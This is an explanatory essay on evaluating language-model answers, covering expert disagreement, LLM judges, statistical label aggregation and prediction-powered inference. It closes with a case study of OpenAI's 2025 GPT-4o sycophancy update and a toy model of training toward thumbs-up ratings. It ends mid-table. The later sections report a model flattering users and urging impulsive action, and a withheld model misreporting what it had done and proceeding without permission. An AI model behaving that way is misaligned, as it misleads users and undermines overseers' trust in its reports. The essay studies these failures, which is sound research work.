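Labels called "gold" may not come from experts. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked two published sets of human rights cases. The first labelled 5,263 cases as findings of no violation, but only 1,143 of those labels were right. Many of the other cases were ones the court had declined to decide, and some contained a violation that a keyword search had missed. A model that classified all these cases correctly would have been marked wrong on most of them. In the second set, 1,005 of 1,045 no-violation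 labels were right.

### LLM judges and law students

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner*, a study of European human rights cases, three senior law students supervised by an expert compared GPT-5.4's reasoning with the court's own in 22 cases. The students agreed much less than the LLM judges did.

The paper calls the students' low alpha for comprehensiveness (0.09) an artefact, because nearly all their scores were high and 87% of them were within one point of each other. This is only partly convincing, because much of that agreement could occur by chance. A distribution with 45% of scores at 5, 35% at 4, 15% at 3 and 5% at 2 has roughly the average and spread that the paper reports. Two people choosing scores at random in those proportions would be within one point of each other about 79% of the time.

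The judges' greater agreement also didn't extend to every criterion. Their alpha was 0.41 for how comprehensive the reasoning was but only 0.08 for how concise it was, slightly below the students' 0.11. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 0.4 points higher than the students on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.5 points lower.

Both groups nonetheless ranked three ways of instructing the model in the same order, with instructions written by a legal expert producing the best reasoning and minimal instructions the worst. LLM judges may therefore be adequate for choosing between instructions even when their scores for a single case are poor evidence. But with only three options, the two groups could have agreed by chance.

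### What written criteria gain and lose

The law students agreed far more often on the simpler question of whether the model had performed each of four steps in the legal test at all, giving the same answer 97% of the time. But almost every response contained almost every step, so this question hardly distinguished good reasoning from bad.

Written criteria often involve this trade-off. The psychiatrists could have agreed much better on boundaries if the rubric had asked whether the reply says it comes from an AI, which anyone can check. But a developer could then raise the score by adding one sentence to every reply, without improving the advice. The rubric would also have adopted C's view that such a reminder is necessary, even though the psychiatrists would still disagree about that.

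Criteria can also miss a danger that nobody thought of when writing them. For example, an answer about a constipated two-month-old could meet the criteria "recommends fluids" and "uses a reassuring tone" and still advise giving the baby water, which is unsafe at that age. In HealthBench Professional, a later test described in *InclusionMed* (2026), physicians write separate criteria for each of the 525 cases, which makes such gaps less likely. The test also adjusts scores for length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

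Good criteria take time to write. Four legal experts working with Namazov and colleagues labelled three pilot decisions independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They did this for three more rounds, with four, two and then three new decisions. Much of the discussion was about what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. A single expert then applied the guidelines to the ten test cases, so we can't tell from those verdicts how much agreement the work had produced.

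Better wording of the criteria alone may only modestly improve agreement among experts. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed more about criteria that required a value judgement than about factual ones, but this distinction and two measures of length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

Criteria also can't supply knowledge that a grader lacks. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in a Polish qualifying exam for a tribunal on public procurement. The official examiners marked the models' written judgments, and GPT-4o marked them separately using criteria taken from the examiners' documents. None of the models passed the written part, and GPT-4o's assessments often diverged from the examiners'. Sixty of the 100 points were for applying the right law and linking it to the facts, which a grader can't assess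 well without knowing the law. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better.

### When to keep the disagreement

Developers usually combine several labels into one by averaging them or taking a majority vote. This makes sense when the disagreement comes from random slips, but less sense when experts hold different defensible views. On boundaries, expert A's scores averaged 3.8 and expert C's averaged 2.1. Averaging the two gives about 3, which reflects neither expert's standard.

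Jafari and colleagues suggest keeping all the ratings and labelling each with the expert's stated approach. The operator of a crisis line could then give more weight to ratings from psychiatrists whose approach suits that service. Choosing which ratings to favour is harder for a general chatbot, because its next user may be idly curious or in immediate danger.

Keeping the whole distribution of expert labels, instead of only the majority verdict, can change which LLM judge looks best. Suppose six of ten experts find a reply acceptable. One judge always accepts it, and another accepts it in 60% of repeated runs. The first judge matches the majority verdict every time and the second only 60% of the time, but the second reproduces the experts' split exactly.

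Elangovan (2025), in *Beyond Correlation*, proposes a measure for such cases based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, this is:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example, the first judge scores 0.24 and the second scores 0, so the second judge is the better match.

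A distribution of labels is only useful if enough people contribute to it, and two raters, the usual number in HealthBench, are far too few. Two randomly chosen physicians would disagree about an answer 18% of the time if 90% of physicians would pass it, and 50% of the time if only half would. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of whether physicians mostly agree about the answer or are evenly divided.

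Developers should treat disagreements over facts differently. If three of ten doctors think a two-month-old can safely drink water, those three are wrong, and a model should not reproduce their 30% share of the answers. The developer should look up the medical guidance and correct the label. Developers need to ask the experts for their reasons before deciding whether to keep a disagreement.

### Missing context and the cost of an expert's hour

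Experts sometimes disagree because each has a different user in mind. They read only the text and never learn who received it. One psychiatrist said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A reply that reassures someone with mild worries may delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill.

The HealthBench data fit this explanation. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation had missing information or ambiguous wording. They disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where medicine had no clear answer, about the same as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). However, the comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians applied, and those for conversations with missing information may have been harder to judge. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

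Professionals in GDPval had the full request and all the accompanying files. Ordinary chats rarely include that much context, so experts may agree less about them. Developers can give experts more context by showing them the earlier messages, with the user's permission, or by asking the user what the answer was for, but only the user can say whether the advice worked.

More context also takes longer to read, and expert time is already expensive. Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts by each model at each of 220 tasks and had three professionals judge each attempt. If the professionals judged one attempt at a time, they would need 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work.

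With a fixed budget, developers can have more answers judged or have more experts judge each one. Suppose they can afford 600 judgements, and differences between answers account for 27% of the variation in scores, as they did across all the psychiatrists' ratings. If the other 73% were random, judging 200 answers three times each would give an average score with a typical error about 24% larger than judging 600 answers once. But developers can't measure how far experts agree if each answer has only one judge. A reasonable compromise is to have most answers judged by one expert each and a random subset judged by several. Assigning experts to answers at random also prevents a strict expert from judging only one model's answers.

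## Statistical methods for combining the sources

A developer might have thumbs ratings for some of a model's answers, an LLM judge's verdict on all of them, and expert labels for two hundred. The simplest way to combine these is to give each source one vote on each answer and take the majority. A theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports this method. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as voters are added.

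A majority vote can be less accurate than its best source when some sources are much more accurate than others. Suppose an expert judges 90% of answers correctly and two users each judge 60% correctly, with independent errors. The majority is right when the expert and at least one user are right (0.9 × 0.84 = 75.6% of cases) or when the expert is wrong but both users are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 3.6%). The total is 79.2%, which is below the expert's 90%, so the developer would do better to ignore the users.

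### Weighing the evidence on one answer

A better method weights each verdict according to its source's error rates. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because a source that approves nearly everything makes different errors from one that rejects nearly everything. Statisticians therefore use both sensitivity, the share of good answers that a source approves, and specificity, the share of bad answers that it rejects.

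Suppose a user and an LLM judge approve an answer and an expert rejects it. The likelihood ratio of each verdict is the chance of that verdict if the answer is good, divided by its chance if the answer is bad:

| Source | Sensitivity | Specificity | Verdict | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 70% | 60% | Thumbs-up | 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75 |
| LLM judge | 85% | 70% | Approval | 0.85 / 0.30 = 2.83 |
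| Expert | 90% | 90% | Rejection | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11 |

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is good after the verdicts are the odds before them multiplied by all three ratios. If half of the model's answers are good, the odds start at 1 and become 1.75 × 2.83 × 0.11 = 0.55, which is a probability of 0.55 / 1.55, or about 0.36. A majority vote would have accepted the answer by two to one.

The starting odds matter too. If 80% of the model's answers are good, the odds start at 4 and the same three verdicts give a probability of about 0.69.

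Multiplying the ratios assumes that the sources err independently, both when the answer is good and when it is bad. If the user and the judge both favour agreeable answers, the thumbs-up adds little information to the judge's approval. In the extreme case it adds none, so the odds are 2.83 × 0.11 = 0.31 and the probability falls to 0.24.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Developers rarely know these error rates in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them when nobody knows the true answers. They were writing about errors in patients' medical records, but the procedure works for any set of sources that judge the same cases:

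1. Guess whether each answer is good, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate each source's sensitivity and specificity and the overall share of good answers.
3. Use these numbers to calculate the probability that each answer is good, as in the example above.
4. Return to step 2, counting an answer with a probability of 0.7 as 70% good and 30% bad, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

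Take 1,000 answers, half of them good, that the user, judge and expert have all assessed with the error rates in the table. Starting from a majority vote, the first estimates are too kind to the user and the judge:

| Source | First estimate: sensitivity, specificity | True values |
|---|---|---|
| User | 77%, 71% | 70%, 60% |
| LLM judge | 89%, 80% | 85%, 70% |
| Expert | 85%, 91% | 90%, 90% |

About 84 of the 1,000 answers match the example, in which only the expert objects. The majority vote counts them all as good. The first update lowers the probability that each is good to 0.70, and the second lowers it to 0.62. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", takes many more rounds to settle at 0.36, the probability calculated from the true error rates.

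The method needs at least three sources. If three sources each approve or reject an answer, there are eight possible combinations of verdicts. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers, which matches the number of unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of good answers. Two sources provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Even with three sources, a second solution that swaps good and bad fits the data equally well, so the developer has to assume that most sources are better than chance.

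The estimates also need many items. *AGORA* (2026) presents a newer method for combining LLM judges that gives more weight to reliable judges and shares evidence between criteria. Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when both methods' assumptions hold.

All these methods assume that the sources measure the same quality, but even one person's ratings and choices may not. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students rate pairs of answers from one to five and, at another time, choose the better answer in each pair. The choice implied by a student's ratings matched their direct choice in only 60% of cases. When the researchers pooled both kinds of judgement, agreement on the clearer cases fell from an alpha of 0.72 to 0.55. A developer who pools star ratings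 with votes may therefore be averaging two different qualities.

### When sources share a mistake

Correlated errors can make Dawid and Skene's method mistake a shared bias for the truth. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and half are agreeable in tone, with no connection between the two. A user and two LLM judges each approve 90% of the agreeable answers and 10% of the others, whether or not they are correct. An expert judges only correctness and is right 90% of the time. The results would be:

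| Source | Accuracy estimated by the method | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| User | 90% | 50% |
| Each LLM judge | 90% | 50% |
| Expert | 50% | 90% |

The method infers a hidden division of the answers into two groups that explains why the sources agree. Here the division is between agreeable and disagreeable answers, and the expert's verdicts appear random.

Real LLM judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on three sets of 1,000 questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges had to choose the better of two answers.

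A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

On the first set, MNLI, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6. Combining the verdicts with Dawid and Skene's method made little difference:

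| Test | Majority of nine | Dawid and Skene's method | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI. The nine actual judges all agreed on 319 of those questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, so unanimity among LLM judges is much weaker evidence than it looks. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors.

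Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI questions. But even on those 179, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Using the best single judge instead of voting requires trusted labels to identify that judge.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such correlations to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused instructions. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's data, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs contained models from two different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

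### Modelling the shared taste

Statisticians can add the shared taste to the model as a second hidden factor. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 to 20 small LLM judges on 12 datasets. On the six datasets where the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts or preferences, the version of CARE designed for such data was more accurate than both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. On two sets of paired answers, Dawid and Skene's method had an accuracy of about 55%, against 70% for majority voting. On a set of summaries, Dawid and Skene's method reached 71%, majority voting 60% and CARE 81%.

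CARE's headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority voting on a set of numerical scores, for which voting is a poor choice. A simple average of the judges' scores was already much better than voting, and CARE reduced the average's error by only about 9%.

Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other ways of combining judges, but did not test CARE. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that modelling the judges' shared taste can recover some of the lost accuracy. However, there still has to be a way to tell which hidden factor is quality and which is taste. By default, CARE treats whatever the judges share most strongly as quality, which in the example of the agreeable answers would be agreeableness.

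Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests and have no definitive test to check them against. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that ignoring shared errors can bias estimates of how accurate the tests are and how common the disease is. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, cites research showing that different forms of dependence between tests are very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. The paper discusses adding definitive results for some patients as a solution.

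### What a few trusted labels repair

Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the default assumption may fail. Suppose the developer in the example picks 40 answers at random and carefully checks whether each is correct. The expert will have judged roughly 36 of them correctly, and the user and each judge roughly 20. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the developer learns that the expert's verdicts track correctness and the others' don't.

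The trusted labels have to include answers on which the cheap sources agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of medical methods, warns that sending only disputed cases to a further test gives biased estimates. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the user and the LLM judge disagree on 410. If an infallible reviewer settled those and the developer assumed the other 590 verdicts were right, the judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 81%, when the true values are 85% and 70%. The estimates are too high because the user and judge agree on the wrong verdict for about 80 answers, which the reviewer never sees.

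*JABER* (2026) applies the same caution to existing labels. When further judges agree with a label, the label may be correct or the judges may share a bias. The method assigns a probability to each explanation and updates both as new judgements arrive.

### Correcting a measured rate

Often a developer doesn't need a verdict on each answer, only the share *p* that are good. A source with known error rates approves most of the good answers and some of the bad ones:

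observed approval = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (observed approval + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If an LLM judge approves 78% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.45, the corrected share of good answers is *p* = (0.78 + 0.45 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.45 − 1) = 0.23 / 0.40 = 0.575. The raw approval rate is about 20 points too high because the judge approves more than half of the bad answers.

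The denominator measures how well the source distinguishes good answers from bad ones. When it is small, the correction magnifies every error. For the lay people in Shekar and colleagues' study of medical answers, the denominator is 0.95 + 0.13 − 1 = 0.08. With such raters, an increase in the approval rate from 90% to 91% would raise the estimated share of accurate answers from 37.5% to 50%.

Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity matter as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes them. With *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity, *a* for observed approval, *N* judged answers, and trusted labels for *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad answers, it is:

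variance = [*a*(1 − *a*)/*N* + (1 − *p*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

In the example, suppose the judge has assessed 10,000 answers and its error rates are estimated from 100 good and 100 bad ones. The corrected estimate then has a typical error of 6.2 percentage points. If experts had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the model, the share they approved would have had a typical error of 3.5 points. Having the judge assess more answers would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the 200 trusted labels used to estimate the judge's error rates.

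A judge therefore has to be quite accurate before the correction saves any expert work. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and half the answers are good, which is the most favourable case, both rates must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

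Lee and colleagues used 10% of the Arena votes to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates as a judge, then corrected the win rates it gave six older models. The average bias fell to nearly zero for all six. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting such an interval with any LLM judge's result. They also show how to narrow it by labelling a few answers of each kind, then labelling more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty.

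### One judge, two models

A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Suppose model A is correct 60% of the time and model B 55%. The judge approves 95% of correct answers from either model, but it rejects 45% of A's wrong answers and only 35% of B's, because B writes more fluently.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 60% | 55% |
| Judge approves | 79% | 81.5% |
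| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 66.25% |

B leads by 2.5 points in the raw scores. The correction divides this false lead by 0.40, so B appears more than six points better when it is really five points worse.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two LLM judges graded answers to mathematics and biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The denominators for the two models were fairly similar in mathematics, but in biology one judge, Mistral Large, had a denominator of only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Sharing one set of trusted labels between the models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

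Fiedler recommends estimating the denominator separately for each model, with its margin of error, before trusting a shared correction. This uses some of the expert time that sharing was meant to save. Sharing may still be unsafe even if the estimates differ by no more than chance could explain, because the set of labels may be too small to reveal a harmful difference.

### Prediction-powered inference

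Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It begins with the average of the cheap signal over all cases, then adds the average gap between expert and signal in a random sample that experts have labelled:

estimate = signal's average over all cases + average of (expert label − signal) in the sample

Suppose a judge approves 78% of 10,000 answers. An expert labels a random 200 of them:

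| | Expert approves | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 124 | 30 | 154 |
| Judge rejects | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

In the sample, the judge approves 77% of the answers and the expert approves 69%, so the judge's rate is eight points too high. Subtracting those eight points from the judge's 78% approval rate for all the answers gives an estimate of 70%.

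For *N* cheap judgements and *n* expert labels, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance as:

variance = Var(signal) / *N* + Var(expert label − signal) / *n*

The first part almost vanishes when *N* is large. The second is small only if the gap between expert and signal varies less than the expert's labels do. In the example, the variance of the gap is 0.2136 and that of the expert's labels is 0.2139, so the estimate has a typical error of 3.3 points, the same as with the 200 labels alone. The judge therefore adds almost no precision, even though it agrees with the expert on 78% of answers.

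A refinement called PPI++ gives the signal only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = expert's average in the sample + *w* × (signal's average over all cases − signal's average in the sample)

With many cheap judgements, the best weight *w* is approximately the covariance between the expert's labels and the signal, divided by the signal's variance. In the example, *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.69 + 0.5 × (0.78 − 0.77) = 0.695. The typical error falls to 2.9 points. The rate correction gives 0.71 for the same data, with a typical error of 6.3 points.

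### Why the sample must be random

Experts often see only the answers that drew complaints, which can badly bias the estimate. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers drew a complaint. The judge approves 70% of these and the expert would approve only 30%, a gap of 40 points. Among the other answers, the gap is about 4.4 points. If the expert labels only the answers with complaints, the 40-point gap is subtracted from the judge's overall approval rate of 78%, giving an estimate of 38% when the true figure is 70%.

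The developer can still sample answers with complaints at a higher rate. The expert could label 100 random answers with complaints and 100 without. Weighting the two gaps by each group's share of all answers then gives 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 4.4, or 8 points, the correct figure. This is also inverse propensity weighting, but here the developer knows the probabilities, having chosen them.

Analysts may also be tempted to use early results to choose which cases to label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method assume they don't, though recent extensions allow it.

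Lee and colleagues show that old labels can also mislead. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Last quarter, 75% of the answers were good, so the judge approved 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of them and appeared to have no bias. This quarter only 50% are good, and the judge approves 60%. Prediction-powered inference adds the gap between the true share and the approval rate in last quarter's labels, which is zero, so its estimate is still 60%. The rate correction uses the judge's 90% approval rate for good answers and 70% rejection rate for bad ones, and gives the correct share, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 50%.

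| | Rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay the same between the labelled answers and the rest | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | The average gap between expert and judge |
| Share of good answers has changed since the labelling | Still works | Biased |
| Labels come from a different model | Works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both | Generally biased |
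| Judge barely separates good from bad | Very unstable | Little gain over the expert labels alone |

Drawing a fresh random sample for each model and period satisfies the assumptions of both methods. Prediction-powered inference is then usually the better choice because its estimates are less noisy.

### How many expert labels this saves

When cheap judgements are plentiful, Dorner and colleagues show that the refined method is worth at most this many times the expert labels alone:

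gain = 1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the signal and the expert's labels. In the example, *ρ* is 0.46 and the gain is 1.26, so the 200 labels are as informative as about 252 labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample, no other unbiased method can do better unless it uses more information about the cases.

They also proved that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model under test is right, *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 and the gain is at most twofold. Developers of the best models are often in this situation because they have no better model to act as judge. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to fourfold. Larger gains are therefore possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

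High agreement doesn't guarantee any savings. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are good, and a program approves 95% of all the answers at random. The program agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and has no bias on average, but its correlation with the truth is zero, so the gain is exactly 1, meaning no savings.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the gain somewhat. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely found gains above 50%.

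Without a correction, a judge weaker than the models it compares can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong. One model answers the same 80 correctly and five more, and a second answers the same 80 correctly and ten more. The judge gives the first model a score of 95 and the second 90, although the second is more accurate.

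### Can a model replace an annotator?

Other researchers ask whether an LLM judge's labels are good enough to use in place of a person's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 cases, which a developer should choose at random:

1. Leave out one annotator, and compare that person's labels and the model's labels with those of the remaining annotators.
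2. Calculate the share of cases in which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share in which the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced share.
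5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, though sometimes only with example labels in its instructions. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to judging language models, in which experts compared conversations with chatbots. Results also varied within datasets. Models that scored photographs of skin lesions passed on colour but did poorly on shape. In a set of replies offering emotional support to LGBTQ teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten aspects.

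A model can pass even if it is worse than the people it is compared with. Suppose three experts label 200 cases, and the model does worse than each expert in 20% of cases, better in 10% and equally well in the rest. The model then does at least as well as each expert in 80% of cases, and each expert does at least as well as the model in 90%, which the allowance reduces to 70%. The model passes, although it is worse than each expert twice as often as it is better. A developer who needs expert quality should use a smaller allowance, which requires more cases.

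The test also measures how closely a model matches other annotators, so the ideal model would always predict their majority verdict, including any mistakes they share. If the annotators disagree a lot, models will usually fail the test, and the developer should check the annotation guidelines before blaming the model.

### Errors in the reference labels

Errors in the reference labels carry over into the estimates from all of these methods. In the example of prediction-powered inference, the estimate of 0.70 is the share of answers that the expert would approve. If the expert's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the share that is truly good is (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.75. More labels would not remove this bias. The developer would need to apply a second correction using the expert's error rates, and measuring those would require a better reference, such as what happened to the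 people who followed the advice.

What the corrected number means also depends on the reference. Lee and colleagues treated the votes of Arena's visitors as the truth, so their correction brings an LLM judge's win rates closer to what visitors prefer, including any preference for long answers.

Accounting for unreliable labels can change the decision whether to use a model. In the study of classroom teaching, where expert ratings were very unreliable, Hardy estimated that adding GPT models' ratings to those of human raters would make the ratings worse. But for some tasks, smaller models trained specifically to rate teaching could cut the cost of human rating by 80% and reduce bias.

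## What to do when users and experts disagree

Statistical methods can estimate how many users are satisfied with a model, or how many of its answers an expert would approve, but they can't determine whether a developer should release a model that users like and experts distrust. OpenAI faced that choice with an update to ChatGPT in 2025, and Meta had a related problem with its chatbot characters.

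### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher training data.

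Results for the update generally looked good, both on fixed sets of questions, including some about the model's behaviour, and in a small A/B test. Users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers felt that this model was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dispelled their unease, so it had to weigh their impressions against good numbers, and it decided to launch.

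The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

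The conflict was therefore partly between two groups of users, those in the A/B test and those who complained in public. Both may have reported their reactions accurately. An A/B test measures the average reaction, while public complaints come from people annoyed enough to post. Users may also like flattery at first and find it annoying after a few days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first and shorter account, supports this second explanation, because it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

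### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI's account of what happened is more certain than its account of why. It knew what it had added to the training, what the tests had found and who had decided to launch. Its "early assessment" of the cause was that changes which had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the shift larger. It did not publish the most direct test, which would be to train the same update without the ratings reward.

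Staff also gave other explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a model designer, who blamed the standing instructions at launch for unintended effects, and the head of model behaviour, who thought the company had used feedback with too little nuance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more definite finding, that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

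The added reward is probably not the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. That version came before the new reward, though it may have learned from ratings in some other way.

The accounts also differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. If the employees are right, managers overruled a specific objection about sycophancy.

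This case can't show how often testers' objections are right. Their objection became public because the launch went badly. If OpenAI overruled other objections and nothing went wrong, it had no reason to publish a post-mortem. A company could measure its testers' accuracy by recording every objection before launch and checking later which ones proved right.

### What OpenAI did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence of problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

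OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. For an October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added a test for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

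There is less evidence about the promised veto. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue without asking permission.

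OpenAI was evidently willing to give up a more capable model, but that model had also done badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. The decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would block a launch in a case like April 2025, when every measurement looked good and only the testers were uneasy.

### Why a useful measure gets worse in training

A rating can be a fairly good measure of a model's answers and still be a poor target for training. Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer:

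| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Users who click thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 69% | 70% |
| Wrong | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong but flattering | 1% | 90% |

At this stage the ratings are informative. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of sound answers but only 32% of wrong ones overall, because flattering answers are too rare to raise the second figure much.

Now suppose the developer trains the model to earn more thumbs-ups. A standard formula for reinforcement learning with a limit on how far the model may drift is:

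new share of each kind ∝ old share × e^(*k* × thumbs-up rate)

Here *k* is the strength of the training, and the developer rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The results are:

| | Before training | *k* = 5 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 69% | 91% | 56% | 2% |
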